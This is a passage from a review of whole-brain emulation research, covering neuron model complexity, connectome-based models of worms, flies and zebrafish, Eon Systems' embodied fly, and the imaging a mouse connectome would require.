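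Most of the pyramidal cell's complexity came from one type of receptor. NMDA receptors are channels at excitatory synapses that pass much more current when the local voltage is already raised. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses, and lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed these receptors, leaving only the faster AMPA type, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units imitated the cell just as well. Even then, the single unit that had imitated the integrate-and-fire neuron wasn't enough.

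A molecular property can change what a whole neuron computes. But the compartment model represents NMDA receptors with an equation relating current to voltage, without simulating any protein molecules. The result is a reason to include the right receptors in a model, but it doesn't justify modeling the brain protein by protein.

Beniaguev and colleagues described the size of their deep network, about 900 units, as an upper bound because a better design might be much smaller. Their result therefore does not show that a brain model needs a network that large for each neuron. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller one.

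Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, found a simplified neuron that can stand in for a detailed one. Their model adds up the inputs on each branch and passes the totals through a small network, which updates a set of memory values that each fade at their own rate. The table shows how many parameters (adjustable numbers) different designs needed to predict the same cell's spikes about equally well.

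| Imitating network | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Temporal convolutional network | about 10 million |
| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 |
| Expressive Leaky Memory neuron | 53,000 |
| Version with separate branches | 8,000 |

Every design modeled the same cell, so the thousandfold range reflects how well each design suited the task. But even the best design needed more than a point neuron has. Spieler and colleagues found that it needed about 20 memory values to match the cell closely, and that its predictions got much worse without a nonlinear way of combining inputs.

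The complexity needed also depends on what one wants to predict. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that a two-layer network, with one layer for the dendrites and one for the cell body, could predict a pyramidal neuron's output. Studies of that period predicted average firing rates, whereas Beniaguev's networks had to predict the output correctly at each millisecond. Timing may matter for only some brain functions, so a network that needs only the average rate could use a much simpler neuron.

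Another reason for caution is that a neuron may behave more simply in a working brain than in isolation. *Learning to combine top-down context and feed-forward representations under ambiguity* cites evidence that nonlinear effects in dendrites are strong in an isolated cell but become blurred when the cell receives as much input as it would in a living animal. It then works well to use a simple rule in which input to the upper dendrites amplifies the cell's response to input to the lower ones. Beniaguev's cell also received heavy input, but modeling it still required a deep network, probably because the network had to predict exact spike times.

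A rat's neurons may be a poor guide to a person's. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compared models of human and rat cells from layers 2 and 3. At every depth tested, artificial neural networks with 128 units per layer imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell. The researchers attribute the difference to the human cell's larger, more complex dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage.

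All of these networks imitate a computer model of a neuron, not a living one, so they also lack whatever that model left out. They are still useful. Beniaguev and colleagues report that their network runs several orders of magnitude faster than the compartment model. *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons* describes another fast imitation, which reproduces how NMDA receptors boost inputs that arrive close together. Modellers who need dendritic effects may therefore be able to include them without simulating thousands of compartments.

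### Whether a network benefits from complicated neurons

That a real neuron is complicated doesn't mean that a network needs complicated neurons. A neuron with active branches can certainly do things that no single point neuron can. Suppose it has to fire for a red circle and for a blue square, but not for a red square or a blue circle. Let r, b, c and s be the strengths of its inputs for red, blue, circle and square, and θ its threshold. To fire for the right pairs it needs

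r + c > θ and b + s > θ

so the four strengths must add up to more than 2θ. To stay silent for the wrong pairs it needs

r + s ≤ θ and b + c ≤ θ

so the same four strengths must add up to no more than 2θ, which is a contradiction. A neuron with two branches can solve the problem if one branch responds only to red and circle together and the other only to blue and square.

But a network of three point neurons can solve it too, with two performing the branches' computations and the third combining their outputs. The important question is whether branches achieve more with the same resources.

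Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, using networks that classify photographs. They gave each neuron 1, 4, 16 or 64 branches while keeping the total parameter count the same. Neurons with more branches use more parameters, so giving each neuron K branches reduced the number of neurons by a factor of √K.

Accuracy barely changed as long as the network kept at least a quarter as many neurons as the standard version. Removing 85 per cent of the parameters lowered accuracy overall but didn't give branched neurons an advantage. Wu and colleagues conclude that the main benefit of branches is reduced communication, because fewer neurons have to send signals to one another. They note that in a computer, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. Long axons also take a lot of resources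 in brains, so dendrites may have evolved partly to reduce wiring.

If so, an engineer who wants only the function could replace each branched neuron with several point neurons. That would be less helpful for copying a particular brain, because the units would no longer correspond to that brain's cells.

Complicated neurons look more useful in tasks that unfold over time. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, trained networks to add spoken digits and to predict the next character in text from Wikipedia. They divided a fixed number of parameters P among N neurons:

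P = N(kₑ + k_c)

Here kₑ is the number of parameters for processing inside each neuron, and k_c is the number for its connections. Networks with neurons of intermediate complexity did best, while those with a great many very simple neurons or a few very complicated ones did badly. Quadrupling the budget for the text task changed the best design from 512 neurons with 15 memory values each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each.

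The branches in Wu's experiments had no memory of earlier inputs, which may explain why they helped so little. But Spieler's neurons have no ion channels, and the researchers could choose the neurons' complexity freely. Spieler's result supports giving artificial neurons some memory and nonlinearity, but it doesn't show that they need a compartment model.

*Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology* (November 2026) also found that the value of branches depends on the conditions. It examined shunting inhibition, in which an inhibitory synapse reduces the effect of other inputs proportionally instead of subtracting a fixed amount. Networks of branched neurons classified images more accurately with shunting than with subtraction, but only when excitatory inputs predominated. Networks of point neurons did worse with shunting than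 with subtraction in almost every arrangement. The point networks were trained with the branched networks' settings, without separate tuning, so the study may have underestimated what point neurons can do.

### What changes when a model has to learn

Engineers usually train artificial networks with an algorithm that uses the final error to adjust every connection. A real synapse can change only in response to signals that reach it, and those signals depend on where it sits on the dendrite. A simplified neuron that initially reproduces the original's spikes could therefore still diverge from it over time, because its synapses may change in the wrong way.

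*Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity* added learning to a large, detailed model of cortex. Each synapse between excitatory cells could strengthen or weaken in response to calcium. Only a small share changed much, and which ones changed depended partly on how synapses clustered along the dendrites. A point neuron can't represent such clusters. However, the researchers made learning depend on calcium in the dendrites from the start, so their results show what follows from that rule, and a simpler one might still produce similar memories.

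Experiments on living animals also suggest that a neuron's branches and cell body can carry different information. In *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026) imaged calcium in the frontal cortex of mice learning to change a skilled movement, recording from the cell bodies of layer 5 neurons and from the tuft, the branches near the brain's surface. They compared errors that the mice corrected with errors that they didn't, which let them separate signals about the mistake from signals about the correction. They found that the tufts and cell bodies represented the movements differently.

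A standard point neuron has only one voltage, so it can't reproduce this difference. But the recordings don't show that the mice needed the difference to learn, and a model with just two or three compartments might reproduce it.

*Transient boosting of action potential backpropagation for few-shot temporal pattern learning* takes this middle course, using neurons with two compartments to learn patterns from a few examples. The researchers acknowledge that their model can't explain how a neuron combines sensory signals with context arriving on other branches. They also left out several ion channels that may affect longer-lasting changes.

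*Local, calcium- and reward-based synaptic learning rule that enhances dendritic nonlinearities* goes further and has a neuron learn to solve problems like that of the red circle and blue square. Each synapse learns using only the calcium around it and a reward signal. The neuron was right about 90 per cent of the time. Noise caused many of the errors, and the neuron did worse when synapses were very far from the cell body. The researchers then let inhibitory synapses learn as well, to make the branches respond more distinctly. The results show that dendrites could help a single cell learn such a task, but not that the brain relies on single cells to do it.

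Simplifying the dendrites can also introduce errors. According to *DendroTweaks*, merging branches can put distant synapses side by side. Clustered inputs are more likely to make a cell fire, so the simplified neuron may respond to combinations of inputs that the real one would ignore. A learning rule that depends on clustering could then strengthen the wrong synapses. The study's software lets modellers simplify a neuron gradually and keep some branches separate.

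A model with the right wiring and synaptic strengths can often leave out neuron shapes and still produce realistic average firing rates over a few seconds of activity. To predict exact spike times, it must include the effects of NMDA receptors and dendrites, though a compact substitute for the detailed neuron can reproduce them. It is still unknown whether such a substitute would learn as a real neuron does over days or months. Researchers could test this by repeating Billeh's experiment with learning included. They would build one version of the network from detailed neurons and another from simplified ones, train both for the same simulated period, and compare the memories stored in each.

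## What worms, fish and flies show about the detail required

Comparing a detailed model with a simplified one shows only whether the two agree. In small animals, researchers can test more directly whether a model is right by mapping the entire nervous system, building a model from the map, and checking its predictions against the living animal. Where the predictions fail, they can look for the biological detail that the model left out.

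### The worm: a complete map and no emulation

The nematode worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has roughly 300 neurons. In 1986 White and colleagues published the first connectome of any animal, after tracing the worm's neurons by hand through printed micrographs for 15 years. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 contacts between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which are channels that let current pass from one neuron to the next. Their map combined sections from five animals. Researchers have since reconstructed about ten more worms individually, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, which makes *C. elegans* the most frequently mapped animal.

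Forty years after the first map, nobody has built a faithful emulation of the worm. The Virtual C. elegans project simulated its motor control in 2005, but had to use machine learning to estimate physical quantities that nobody had measured. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, aimed to model everything from ion channels to behaviour. But experimenters had recorded only a few of the worm's ion channels, so its modellers had to infer the others from related channels in other species. Their simulated worm can crawl, but when Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed it in 2025, it couldn't yet follow a scent or learn, and its neurons drove its muscles without receiving sensory feedback from its body.

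The worm's connectome shows where neurons touch, but not how strong each synapse is, and often not its sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how the neurons affect one another. They engineered worms whose neurons fire in response to purple light and glow when active. Every 30 seconds they stimulated a single neuron with a narrow beam and recorded how the others responded.

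In 113 worms, researchers tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They called a pair functionally connected if the second neuron responded reliably when they stimulated the first, even if the signal passed through other neurons on the way. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met this strict standard.

Randi and colleagues then repeated the experiment in a computer model built from the connectome. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses and inferred its sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from gene expression. Pairs for which the model predicted a large response tended to respond more strongly in real worms, but overall the predictions were poor. Their R², which would be 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate.

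To see what was missing, the researchers used a program to find the connection strengths and signs that best fitted the measurements, without adding any connections. The fit improved but remained poor, so unknown strengths and signs seem to explain only part of the failure.

Another part comes from signals that don't use synapses. Neurons release neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any neuron with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues tested 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides. The mutants had fewer functional connections than normal worms, and their responses matched the wiring somewhat better.

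A neuron called RID shows the difference. It has few outgoing synapses, all weak, and the wiring model predicted that three types of neuron would not respond to it. In ordinary worms all three responded strongly, while in the mutants their responses were weak or absent. All three have receptors for peptides that RID makes. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through peptides, about as quickly as other functionally connected pairs do. Peptides can also reverse the effect a modeller would expect. One sensory neuron has the machinery to inhibit its partner through the transmitter glutamate, but excites it because of the peptides it also releases.

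The experiment has some weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the engineered strain was unhealthy, crawling at about a seventh of the normal speed even when free to move. The wiring model also relied on assumptions about timing that may be wrong. But many pairs of neurons with a direct synapse showed no functional connection, and that finding doesn't depend on the model.

### A second network made of peptides

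Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped which of the worm's neurons could send peptides to which others. They started with a laboratory screen of more than 55,000 peptide-receptor combinations and kept 92 pairings of peptide and receptor genes whose products react at low concentrations. They then used data on gene expression in each neuron to identify which cells make the peptides and which make the receptors.

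They also had to decide how far a peptide can travel. For 21 of the 23 receptors they checked, some neurons with the receptor didn't touch any neuron that makes the matching peptide, which suggests that peptides travel beyond direct contact. They therefore assumed that peptides could reach any neuron in the same bundle of fibres. Under that assumption, peptides make 34 per cent of all possible connections between neurons, compared with 2.5 per cent for synapses. If peptides can spread through a whole body region, such as the head, the figure rises to 44 per cent.

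Only about 5 per cent of the peptide connections link neurons that also share a synapse. That is not strong evidence that the two networks are unrelated, because peptide connections outnumber synaptic ones almost 14 to 1, so the overlap could not exceed about 7 per cent. Individual cells are better evidence of what a map of synapses leaves out. The worm's CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but many peptide connections in both directions. Two other neuron types, AVD and PQR, could communicate through 18 different combinations of peptide and receptor.

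The peptide map shows possible signals, whether or not the worm uses them. This helps explain why a third of all neuron pairs have a peptide connection when only 6 per cent passed Randi's test. Some peptides act over hours, and many change how a neuron responds to other inputs without activating it, so a 30-second recording would miss their effects.

These studies make a good case for including some molecular data in a model of the worm, but they don't show that the model must simulate molecules. Once researchers know which neurons make a peptide and which can detect it, they can represent its effect as another, slower kind of connection between neurons. They would still have to measure how strong the effect is and how long it lasts.

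### Worms with bodies

The most complete worm model so far is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It combines a nervous system, a soft body and an environment, according to the review *From small brains to smart machines*. The modellers took the shapes and connections of the neurons from anatomical data and fitted their electrical behaviour to recordings. Neural activity contracts the simulated muscles, which move the body, and the movement changes what the worm senses next.

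The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive target, as real worms do, according to *The embodied brain* (2026), a review of models that combine brains with bodies. The model improves on OpenWorm, which linked brain and body in only one direction, from brain to body. But many different nervous systems could produce a movement this simple, so it is weak evidence that the simulated neurons are behaving correctly.

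*A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* models a smaller circuit, the one that switches the worm between crawling forward and reversing. It stimulates each simulated neuron in turn and compares the responses with Randi's measurements from real worms. This is a much harder test of a model than watching it move. With no input, the network settles into a state that favours crawling forward, a bias that earlier researchers had also reported.

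### A fly brain made of point neurons

The fruit fly's brain has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, yet a simple model has predicted parts of its behaviour surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues built the model from 127,400 point neurons and about 50 million synapses (*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, 2024). They took the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome of one adult female's brain. They decided which neurons excite and which inhibit using software that infers a neuron's transmitter from the appearance of its synapses.

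Their neurons follow the leaky integrate-and-fire model, with a membrane time constant of 20 milliseconds. The input from synapses, g, takes the place of the injected current's term RI, and fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds:

τ dg/dt = −g

When an upstream neuron fires, g changes after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds by

w = ±0.275 mV × number of synapses

with a plus sign for excitation and a minus sign for inhibition. If the voltage reaches 7 mV above rest, the neuron fires, returns to rest and cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.

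If a spike arrives through 100 excitatory synapses, the input g jumps by 27.5 mV. But g fades before the membrane can respond fully, so the voltage peaks at about 4.3 mV above rest and the neuron doesn't fire. About 160 synapses would have to be active at once to make it fire from rest.

The model's only free parameter is the 0.275 mV figure. Shiu and colleagues took the rest from earlier work on flies, so they had little room to tune the model to give the right answers. But they also made drastic assumptions. In the model, every neuron has the same electrical properties and no shape. There are no gap junctions, no neuropeptides acting at a distance, and no internal states such as hunger. Every neuron is silent until something drives it, and synapses never change.

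To simulate the taste of sugar, researchers made the model fly's sugar-sensing neurons fire and checked whether this activated MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the real wiring, MN9 fired in every simulation. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depended on the details of the connectome, and most networks with similar overall statistics would not have produced it.

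### How good the fly model's predictions were

Shiu and colleagues checked 164 of their model's predictions against experiments and found 91 per cent consistent. They tested most of the predictions by using light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but four of them did.

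That is 101 correct predictions out of 106, or 95 per cent. But only 14 types had any effect, so always predicting "no effect" would have scored 87 per cent. A more informative result is that the fly model found 10 of the 14, with one false alarm. On the remaining tests, its accuracy was 84 per cent, as Shiu and colleagues report.

Some of the successes would have been hard to guess by looking at the connectome. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The numbers are similar, but the model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the grooming neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. In the model, inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's signal, though nobody had yet tested that explanation in a living fly.

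The model also predicted that certain taste neurons, called Ir94e, would suppress feeding, though not enough to stop a fly from eating very sweet food. Experiments confirmed both predictions. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons helped attract flies to mild salt.

The model's errors also suggest what detail it lacks. It wrongly predicted that activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom would have no effect. In a real fly, Phantom probably works by quieting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the feeding circuit. In the model, that second neuron is already silent, so Phantom can't quiet it. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in real flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to produce neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the whole cell had been silenced. As in the worm, a signal missing from the connectome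 seems to be responsible.

So for short reflexes, a connectome with the right signs can replace much of the biological detail. But reflexes may be an unusually easy case. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* analysed the fly's wiring mathematically and found that the brain's activity is best described by small, independent groups of neurons, so stimulating one group has little effect on the rest. If that is true of living flies, a model can be badly wrong about most of the brain and still predict feeding correctly.

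### Working out what the connectome leaves open

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, dealt with missing measurements differently. They modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They estimated the neurons' unknown properties by training the model to do what the circuit is thought to do, whereas Shiu's team gave all the neurons the same properties.

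Neurons of the same type shared the same properties, which left only 734 unknown numbers: a time constant and a resting voltage for each type, and the strength of a single synapse for each pair of connected types. The researchers adjusted these numbers until the model could calculate how the image was moving in video sequences. They used no recordings from a fly's brain for this training.

They trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with 26 published studies of real flies. Together, these versions correctly predicted whether light or dark triggers the stronger response in each of the 32 cell types for which experimenters know the answer. The versions also identified the neurons known to detect the direction of motion.

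Lappalainen and colleagues then withheld different kinds of information to see which predictions suffered:

| What the model had | Light or dark preference | Detection of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Full wiring, trained on the task | accurate | accurate |
| Full wiring, random properties, no training | accurate | poor |
| Only which cell types connect, trained | poor | poor |
| Which neurons connect and the signs, but no synapse counts, trained | accurate | finds which cells detect direction, but not which direction they prefer |

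This is one of the clearest experiments on how much detail a brain model needs, and it shows that the answer depends on what the model has to predict. A modeller needs the signs of the connections, but not the neurons' own properties, to predict whether a cell prefers light or dark. Predicting which direction of motion a motion detector prefers requires both synapse counts and training.

The model left out neuromodulators, electrical synapses and most of the neurons' shapes. Its neurons could have a single compartment because many neurons in this part of the fly are small enough for the voltage to be nearly the same throughout. The researchers used many compartments for one very large neuron.

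Even with the full wiring, training didn't always reach the same solution. One motion-detecting cell type, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. In some of the 50 trained models it preferred upward motion, in others downward motion, and in the rest neither. The upward models did the task best by a small margin, with an average error of 5.297 compared with 5.316 for the downward ones. A single measurement from a living fly would be enough to choose between them. In the models with the correct T4c response, two cell types that feed into T4c also behaved correctly.

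*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, by Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar, presents a general theory of this problem. They use one artificial network, the teacher, to stand in for the brain. They then train a second network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's activity. The student has the same wiring as the teacher, but its neurons and synapses have different properties. They found that knowing a network's wiring, and even the task it performs, is often not enough to determine how it behaves.

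A network of two neurons shows why. Suppose they excite each other through synapses of strength w, and each responds to its input with a gain k. If both fire at rate r, the firing-rate equation becomes

τ dr/dt = −r + kwr = (kw − 1)r

With w = 2 and k = 0.4, the product kw is 0.8 and any activity dies away. With k = 0.6, it is 1.2 and the activity grows until something stops it. The connectome is the same in both cases, but a recording from either neuron would show which case applies and so would let us predict the other neuron's activity too.

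*Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a 2026 paper that discusses this theory, reports a similar result for larger networks, where recordings from a small subset of neurons can be enough to remove the ambiguity. This is encouraging for larger brains, where researchers may eventually map every neuron but will be able to record from only a few.

Connection strengths are also easier to infer when most pairs of neurons aren't connected, because every missing connection is one less strength to estimate. Lappalainen and colleagues showed this with artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring but not its connection strengths, then trained the copy on the same task. The activity of matching neurons in the original and the copy had a typical correlation of 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80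 per cent did. When the researchers also had rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 in every case. Real brains are sparsely wired, but a peptide network that links a third of all pairs of neurons is much denser, which could make its strengths harder to infer.

### Eon's fly in a simulated body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, released a video of a simulated fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and starts to eat. *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's announcement, said that the simulation had "91% behavior accuracy" and needed only the connections, their weights, their signs and a simple neuron model. The 91 per cent appears to be the score from Shiu's 164 tests. Those tests used a brain model without a body, so the figure doesn't measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one.

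Two days later Eon Systems published a more careful technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The virtual fly's brain is Shiu's model, and Lappalainen's model supplies the activity of the visual system. Its body is NeuroMechFly, an existing simulation with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts what the body touches or tastes into activity in sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands for the body.

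The brain model controls some of the simulated fly's behavior. Simulated dust activates touch neurons in the antennae, and the signal travels through the connectome to neurons that trigger grooming. Sugar activates the feeding circuit in the same way. Other output neurons set the fly's speed and turning direction.

But separate controllers, not the connectome, work out how the legs move. Their developers had trained them to imitate the movements of real flies. Eon's team also chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body, and used only a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that run from a fly's brain to its nerve cord. Eon calls the visual system "decorative" because it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. The company compares its approach to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. In that analogy, the brain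 model operates the steering wheel and pedals, and the trained controllers replace the engine.

Bing Wen Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington showed how misleading the walking can be. *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that they connected a simulation of the worm's connectome to a fly's body and used reinforcement learning to train the link between them. The fly walked, although worms have no legs. Srinivas Turaga, one of the leaders of the visual-system study, told The Transmitter that any random network attached to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and said the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

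The criticism applies more to the walking than to the choice of behaviour. In Shiu's earlier test, shuffled wiring almost never activated the feeding neuron, so the link from sugar to feeding probably depends on the fly's connectome. Eon could test this by shuffling the connectome, keeping the body and its controllers unchanged, and seeing which behaviours remain. Its technical account doesn't include such a test.

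The same test would help judge other embodied models. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into the trained controller. A model like this is evidence about the fly's brain only to the extent that it works better than the same model with different wiring.

Eon's fly can't learn from experience, because its synaptic strengths come from the connectome and no rule in the model changes them. If it finds food in one corner, it will be no more likely to go there next time. Adding some learning rule would be easy, but finding the rule real flies use is much harder. A connectome records a single moment, so it doesn't show which synapses would change, how much they would change, or which neuromodulators would have to be present.

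### Maps that continue below the neck

Eon's trained controllers replace the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which wasn't part of the connectome that Shiu used. Two newer maps include it. The first, of a female's brain and nerve cord, appeared in Nature in June 2026. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that local circuits for the body parts involved control many of the fly's behaviours, rather than a central hub in the brain. If so, a model that imitates the nerve cord's output with trained software leaves out much of the system that produces behaviour.

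The second map, published in September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole central nervous system of a male fly. It has more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections, and is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons, according to *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). Berg and colleagues compared it with a female brain and found 8,069 cell types that are the same in both sexes, 138 that differ, 289 found only in males and 71 found only in females. The differences are mostly in higher brain centres, while the neurons for sensation and movement are largely the same.

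This is useful for modelling a typical fly, because it suggests that a circuit measured in one animal will often be a good guide to the same circuit in another. Shiu's model already relied on this when it used one fly's wiring to predict the behaviour of others, so its success is weak evidence about whether an individual can be copied.

Researchers are also using the new maps to model particular circuits. Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, describe LT52, a type of visual neuron unknown before the connectome. Researchers combined several maps to trace a path of three synapses from position sensors in the fly's front legs to LT52. LT52 connects to neurons that steer the fly towards moving objects and probably inhibits them, which suggests that it stops a grooming fly from turning towards its own leg. Recordings show that LT52 responds more strongly to the fly's own movements than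 to objects it sees, but nobody has yet confirmed the rest by switching the neuron off.

Kyllmann and Keesey consider connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. They say a wiring diagram can't supply, among other things, the true strengths of synapses, the excitability of neurons, gap junctions, plasticity and the state of neuromodulators.

### Fish: recording and mapping the same brain

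Larval zebrafish are transparent, so researchers can watch their brains at work through a microscope. The best recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain, compared with about half of the worm's neurons, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Calcium imaging typically takes only 1 to 30 measurements a second. Voltage imaging is fast enough to catch individual spikes and has reached tens of thousands of neurons in fish, but only in short recordings.

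*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) turned one of these recordings, which covers more than 70,000 neurons in a single larval zebrafish, into a public test of how well models forecast the neurons' activity. Because the test is shared, very different models can be compared fairly. In a similar effort with worms, Simeon and colleagues (2024) pooled recordings from 284 animals, and their best networks could forecast activity for up to about 20 seconds.

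But a program can forecast activity without resembling a brain. Simeon's networks are simulations that learned statistical patterns from past activity. They didn't model the worm's wiring, senses or behaviour, and they may fail when someone silences a neuron. This is why Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference.

Researchers are also mapping the synapses of the fish used in ZAPBench, which makes that fish more valuable than the benchmark alone. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain announced a preliminary version of Fish Fire&Wire, a dataset that combines activity and structure from one larval zebrafish. Modellers can use data like this to test whether a fish's own wiring improves forecasts of its activity, and whether another fish's wiring works as well. If the fish's own wiring is much better, that would be direct evidence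 about what it takes to copy an individual.

Januszewski and Jain also announced a forthcoming map of both the structure and the molecular types of neurons across a whole zebrafish brain, the first for any vertebrate. It should supply some of the molecular annotation that most connectomes lack.

Fish also provide evidence that the body matters. Zebrafish swim along with moving surroundings, which helps them hold their place in a current. *The embodied brain* describes how Liu and colleagues studied this response in 2025 using a simulated fish called simZFish. They changed parts of its controller in ways that would be impossible in a live animal and found that the behaviour depended closely on how the neural network and the body worked together. They then built a robot fish to check the results. A brain model with accurate neurons could therefore still behave wrongly if it were connected to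 the wrong body.

One of the few connectome-based models of learning comes from another fish, the elephantnose fish, which senses its surroundings with electricity. A circuit in its hindbrain learns to predict some of the signals it will receive. A team led by Columbia University combined a connectome of part of this circuit with other data to explain how it learns. Januszewski and Jain call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain to date. The model covers one specialised circuit, but it shows that a static map can help explain learning when researchers also know how the synapses change.

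### Testing the details in small animals first

Zanichelli and colleagues describe models on seven scales and propose a minimum level on each that a model must reach to count as an emulation. They call a model that meets these minimums a minimal brain emulation. The table shows the two ends of each scale and where Shiu's fly model falls.

| Scale | Least detailed | Most detailed | Shiu's fly model |
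|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring | random or artificial | complete, verified connectome | connectome |
| Neurons included | small circuit | whole body | about 91% of the brain, no nerve cord |
| Cell types | one | diverse, possibly including glia | excitatory and inhibitory |
| Plasticity | none | full, including growth and loss of connections | none |
| Neuron model | units without spikes | compartments | point neurons |
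| Neuromodulation | none | several interacting systems | none |
| Timing | none, or very coarse | microseconds | individual spikes |

To count as a whole-brain model, a model must include at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons, and the fly model only just does. It gets the lowest rating on the scale for plasticity and neuromodulation. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models of all species, and none scored highly on every dimension. They also stress that meeting the minimum would only make a model a candidate. How faithfully it reproduces the animal has to be measured separately.

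They don't claim to know which details a faithful emulation needs. It is still unclear whether it needs gap junctions, particular proteins, glia or neuromodulators, which makes it hard to decide what data to collect. They propose a "detail-first" strategy, in which researchers would measure activity, wiring and molecules in the same individual worms, fish and flies, build models that use all of this data, and find out which parts the models can do without. Researchers would then use the results to work out rules for inferring how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, and apply those rules to mammals, in which nobody expects to record every neuron.

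The Human Brain Project could not check its rules for predicting missing data against a complete brain. In a worm or a larval fish, researchers can check a rule against nearly every cell. Lappalainen showed how this can work by withholding synapse counts and signs from the model to test their value.

Reconstructing neurons is also becoming much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that it cost about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome and costs about $100 per neuron in recent zebrafish projects. The shortage of people may be harder to fix. Zanichelli's team thinks fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

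The main risk is that results from small animals won't hold for large ones. Peptides can drift across a worm's head in seconds, but Randi and colleagues point out that they may act more slowly, weakly or locally in a mammal's much larger brain. Few of the worm's neurons fire spikes. Many of the fly's visual neurons are small enough to model as a single compartment, whereas a rat's pyramidal cell has long dendrites whose NMDA receptors change what it computes. A detail that a fly model can omit may therefore be essential in a mouse model, and researchers will have to retest at least some of the rules in mammalian tissue.

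## What a mouse or human brain would take in data and computing

A fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse's about 70 million and a person's about 86 billion. Researchers need much larger maps and recordings to find out whether the lessons from flies and fish hold in mammals. A model of a whole mammalian brain would also need far more computing power.

### From tissue to wiring map

Before slicing a preserved brain, researchers stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which stick to cell membranes and show up under an electron microscope. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (nm) across, so each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, has to be 10 to 20 nm wide. Software aligns the images and groups the voxels that belong to the same cell. People have to find and correct its mistakes, which either split one neuron into pieces or merge two into one.

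Even very rare tracing errors matter. An axon 1 millimetre long passes through 50,000 sections if each is 20 nm thick. If the software makes a tracing error in one section out of every 100,000, and these errors are independent, it will follow the whole axon correctly about 61 per cent of the time. For an axon 1 centimetre long, the figure falls below 1 per cent.

Imaging is slow, but it is easy to predict how long it will take. The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that each microscope can average up to 200 million voxels a second over months of operation. A mouse brain has a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, which planners often round up to 500. At 10 nm per voxel, 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels, which 20 microscopes would take about four years to image.

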